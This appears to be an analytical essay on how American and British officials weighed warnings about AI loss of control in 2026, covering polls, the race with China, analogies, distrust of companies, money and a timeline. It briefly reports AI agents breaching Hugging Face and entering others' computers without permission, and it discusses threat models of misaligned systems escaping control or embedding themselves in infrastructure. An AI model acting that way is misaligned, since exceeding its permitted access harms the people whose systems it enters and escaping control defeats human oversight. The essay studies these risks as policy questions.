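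Field also tested whether short readings change people's opinions. He gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including a piece by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved only slightly whichever text people read, and he could not show that any of them had an effect. A five-minute reading is weak evidence of how an hour with Geoffrey Hinton would affect someone, but the result suggests that a warning alone seldom changes how someone thinks AI works.

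General education does not predict concern either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did so in 2024. The dates and samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

Expert disagreement gives officials a good reason to hesitate. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the subject, because 77 per cent of Field's respondents, including most of the academics, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Officials who accept the same expert's estimate can still want different policies.

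### A weapon or a new kind of electricity

Officials who have not studied AI have to compare it with something they know. Those who compare it to a weapon ask who holds it. JD Vance's sabre, the Justice Department's "bad actors" and the export controls on Anthropic's models all reflect this comparison. Officials who compare AI to a general-purpose technology such as electricity ask who will adopt it first and who will profit. At a March 2026 Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", industry witnesses described AI that fills labour shortages and saves lives. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the hearing as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios.

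Both comparisons can hide misalignment, because neither a sabre nor an electric current has aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) shows where this happens in experts' versions of the two comparisons. The dominance doctrine holds that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others, which assumes that the operators can keep the system under control. The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the existing order, which rules out catastrophe from the start. The extinction doctrine, like the dominance doctrine, expects rapid progress, but it rejects the assumption that operators can keep control. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, founded ControlAI, so the team's sympathies are with the extinction doctrine. They are still right that the dominance and extinction doctrines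 disagree mainly about control.

People who hold either picture can also take the danger seriously. Soldiers have always worried about weapons that go off by themselves, and the Pentagon requires an off switch for that reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, using them to gain a decisive advantage over a rival may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. Dan Hendrycks both warns of the danger and favors a national security approach. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that a national security lens is the most effective way to address AI's challenges.

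People who think of AI as being like electricity can treat misalignment as a product fault. Governments wrote rules for wiring without believing that electric current was malevolent. Josh Hawley took this approach at the September hearing when he said, "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, according to Liu, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group did not ask for damages. It asked the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, which a judge could do without taking a view on superintelligence. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

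Research on AI policy confirms that people draw on familiar cases. Leach describes participants in the Senate hearings relying on their usual ways of thinking about technology and society. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, finds that scholars keep comparing AI to nuclear weapons because nuclear history offers a precedent for a technology that forced strategists to rethink their approach. They do so even though they acknowledge that AI is a general-purpose technology.

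Whether officials compare AI to electricity or to a weapon predicts fairly well which dangers they will name. It is less clear that the comparison causes their policy. Someone who already opposes regulation has a reason to prefer the comparison with electricity, and the Trump administration uses both, promoting American AI abroad as an export and restricting it as a weapon.

### The race argument

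Those who think the United States must race China have a coherent case. They expect that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of improving AI. A country with a small lead would then pull further ahead, because its better systems would improve AI faster, and it could use them to build weapons and defences that no rival could match. Any government that held back would risk permanent subordination to one that did not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and cites a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

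Many members of Congress reach the practical conclusion without relying on the theory. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had cited China in rejecting an emergency session, also ruled out a moratorium and said companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, said there was no need to slow down since China was not doing so, but that companies should focus their engineering on safety.

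Rendall and colleagues reply that racing brings three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, for example if it encouraged governments to automate nuclear decisions or convinced one of them that a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. And the winner might lose control of what it built. According to RTTNews (2026), Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, made the last point at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, saying the United States could be "racing to build" its own potential adversary.

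*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be the worst kind of accident, which is a reason not to race to build it. Racing also shifts people and money from control research to capabilities research. The argument takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so it should interest an official who thinks the chance is small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that removing safety rules to win the race would make national security risks worse, including the risk that a misaligned system embeds itself too deeply in critical infrastructure for anyone to remove it safely.

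Supporters of racing can answer that American restraint would not remove these risks, because they exist in China too. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, which would weaken that answer. But China's aims could change, and outsiders cannot see everything it is doing.

Others doubt that leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. If these sceptics are right, the race matters less, and loss of control is probably less urgent as well. Officials who justify racing by predicting rapid change therefore cannot consistently dismiss the danger on the grounds that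 change will be slow.

The two sides disagree about a few quantities that they almost never state. Invented numbers can show how these quantities interact. Suppose that a country that races is certain to finish ahead of its rival and has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If the rival finishes first, it runs the same 10 per cent risk, and it dominates if it keeps control.

| Policy | Own risk of losing control | Chance the rival finishes first | Overall risk of loss of control | Chance the rival dominates |
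|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Long pause, rival does not match it | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Light measures, rival does not match them | 8% | 5% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Long pause, rival matches it | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The unmatched pause reduces the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points and gives the rival a 45 per cent chance of dominance. It is justified only for someone who thinks loss of control is more than 18 times as bad as living under the rival, as a person who equates loss of control with extinction may well think. For light measures, such as incident reports and outside checks, the threshold is about 2.4 times as bad. An official who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 10, and expects the long pause to halve it, would have to think loss of control about 2,000 times as bad to support that pause.

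The matter would therefore be settled by evidence about how quickly extra time makes systems safer, how long the American lead is, and whether China would match a pause in a way that others could verify. The US-China dialogue could help answer the third question, so it is worth taking seriously even if it produces little at first. The light measures have much smaller drawbacks than the pause, so officials such as Johnson, who use the race argument to defend self-regulation, must have other reasons as well.

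### Distrust of the people giving the warning

One reason is that some officials distrust the companies. Ted Cruz told Raw Story in September that he had heard "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott, the Florida Republican, said that when he was governor, businesses asked for regulation because they did not want competition. As a test of sincerity, he said that people with families should not build something that would kill them. Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. Trump went further and called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

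Clément Delangue's suspicion deserves more attention because AI agents had attacked his company. In June, a month before the attack, he said that a "too dangerous" label might be good marketing for a frontier company, according to Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026). He remained suspicious after the attack, telling the Security Council that it had shown how AI can stoke public fear, especially when people describe it in human terms or with science-fiction imagery, and that "fear-based narratives" were a bad way to make decisions. He thought the biggest risk was asymmetry, with powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries.

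Delangue was right that talk of rebellion adds nothing to the technical record. But he also had a business to protect, since Hugging Face depends on open models, which rules written out of fear might restrict, and it was being sold to Nvidia for nearly $13 billion. Scott's test is better, and some people pass it, including Jacob Coxon, who left the industry, and Hinton, who left Google.

Distrust of AI companies seems to influence officials' choice of remedy more than their view of the danger. Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks in the same month that he complained of rent-seeking. Johnson, who thought the warnings overstated, was willing to trust the same companies to police themselves. A senator who fears that incumbents will capture a licensing agency can still support liability, as Hawley does.

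### Party, money and committee territory

Before the summer of 2026, a count of members' statements found no obvious left-right pattern in who took AGI seriously. Rozen reported that after Coxon's resignation in September, Democrats led the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Trump's opposition probably explains some of that difference. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, one Republican who publicly rejected the word "hoax", was about to retire, and even he wanted the industry to write the first rules. He is only one senator, but his case fits the idea that some Republicans kept their doubts about the president's position to themselves.

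Campaign money is a more popular explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of building a large fund to punish candidates who oppose the regulations it prefers. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the network's main donors, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million between them, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Citing an analysis by The Intercept, it reports that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and largely stopped after the industry saw how unpopular data centres were, with only 5 per cent of their direct spending going to contested races in the general election.

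Supporters of tougher rules had donors too. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described tens of millions of dollars being spent for and against AI, along the industry's own political divisions. The donor networks defeated one of their targets, and other members of Congress may have noticed. But donors also pick candidates who already agree with them, and no bill on loss of control has reached a floor vote that could show whether the money had an effect.

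Campaign money gives legislators some grounds for distrust. On 9 September, according to LaCasse, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and said it would build global standards "even if that means slowing" its models' progress. OpenAI's president had helped finance a campaign fund that candidates who favoured strict rules had reason to fear.

Disputes over committee jurisdiction explain legislative delay much better than they explain what officials believe about the warnings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against a House select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, even though their party had called most loudly for rules.

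### June to October 2026

The same officials faced very different evidence at the beginning and end of the summer of 2026, which makes that summer a rough natural experiment. On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing called "AI and the American Dream", with innovation, affordability and "American Dominance" in the subtitle (AI Now Institute, 2026). According to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), Elizabeth Warren was concerned about advanced chips reaching China and the economic damage that unregulated companies could do. By 30 September another Senate committee was asking how to defend the country against rogue agents. The contrast between the hearings exaggerates the change, because the committees have different responsibilities, but members' statements changed too.

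The sequence helps to separate the causes:

- **Late July:** Within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill. Maria Cantwell cited the breach at a Senate Commerce hearing a week after the disclosure, and the Senate Commerce Committee reports that she used it to argue for federal testing. All three already worked on AI.
- **8 to 10 September:** The wider reaction in Congress came only with Coxon's resignation, seven weeks after the disclosure, though members had spent much of that time in recess.
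- **9 to 12 September:** OpenAI asked for mandatory rules and Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Both came so soon after Coxon's message that nobody can separate their effects.
- **15 to 29 September:** Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on the 15th, according to Roll Call. By the 29th Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.

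The election is the most obvious confounder, but interest did not fall after 3 November, as it should have if the election had been the only cause. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the vote. Later that month, members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen representatives joined. The caucus intends to assess incidents quickly for Congress.

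The incentive remained after the election, however. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the poll cannot show how many voters were worried about AI itself. Panellists in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) had predicted that politicians would react to how people explained the results, whatever voters had meant.

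Ministers' language also hardened in Britain, which had no general election that autumn, so the incidents, or the specialists' interpretation of them, must have had some effect beyond American electoral politics. But Britain shared the other confounders, including the new tone of the laboratory heads, and it had a new prime minister.

Trump and Johnson had the same information as everyone else and did not change their position on regulation. Delangue experienced the attack firsthand and later complained about fear. The incidents made officials pay attention, but they interpreted them to fit opinions they already held, much as Field's experts did with their readings.

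### Which explanations hold up best?

The race argument is the best-supported explanation for why American officials who admit the danger still refuse to slow down. They give it as their reason, some Democrats share it, and it persisted through a summer of incidents. It explains less well why they resist safeguards that impose little burden, and it explains little about Britain, which is not competing to be first.

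The incidents best explain when officials spoke. They rank next, below the race argument, because they do little to predict which conclusion an official will reach.

Officials' competing pictures of AI rank third as an explanation. They explain which dangers official documents name and omit, across several agencies and years, but nobody has shown that changing an official's picture of AI changes the official's policy. Party affiliation ranks just below. Its influence was clear in September 2026 but hard to detect before then, which suggests loyalty to a president more than a settled difference between the parties over AI.

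Expert disagreement and distrust of the companies are weaker explanations. Both are real, but each is compatible with almost any position, as Cruz's two roles show. Donations rank last because the only evidence so far is that money and caution coincide. That ranking reflects the lack of votes to study, and a few recorded votes in 2027 could raise it.

The effect of party would be easier to test. Members who leave Congress in January 2027 will no longer need a president's endorsement or a donor's money. If retiring Republicans start describing the danger as Hawley does, or say they always thought it serious, then party pressure has kept some agreement out of the public record.
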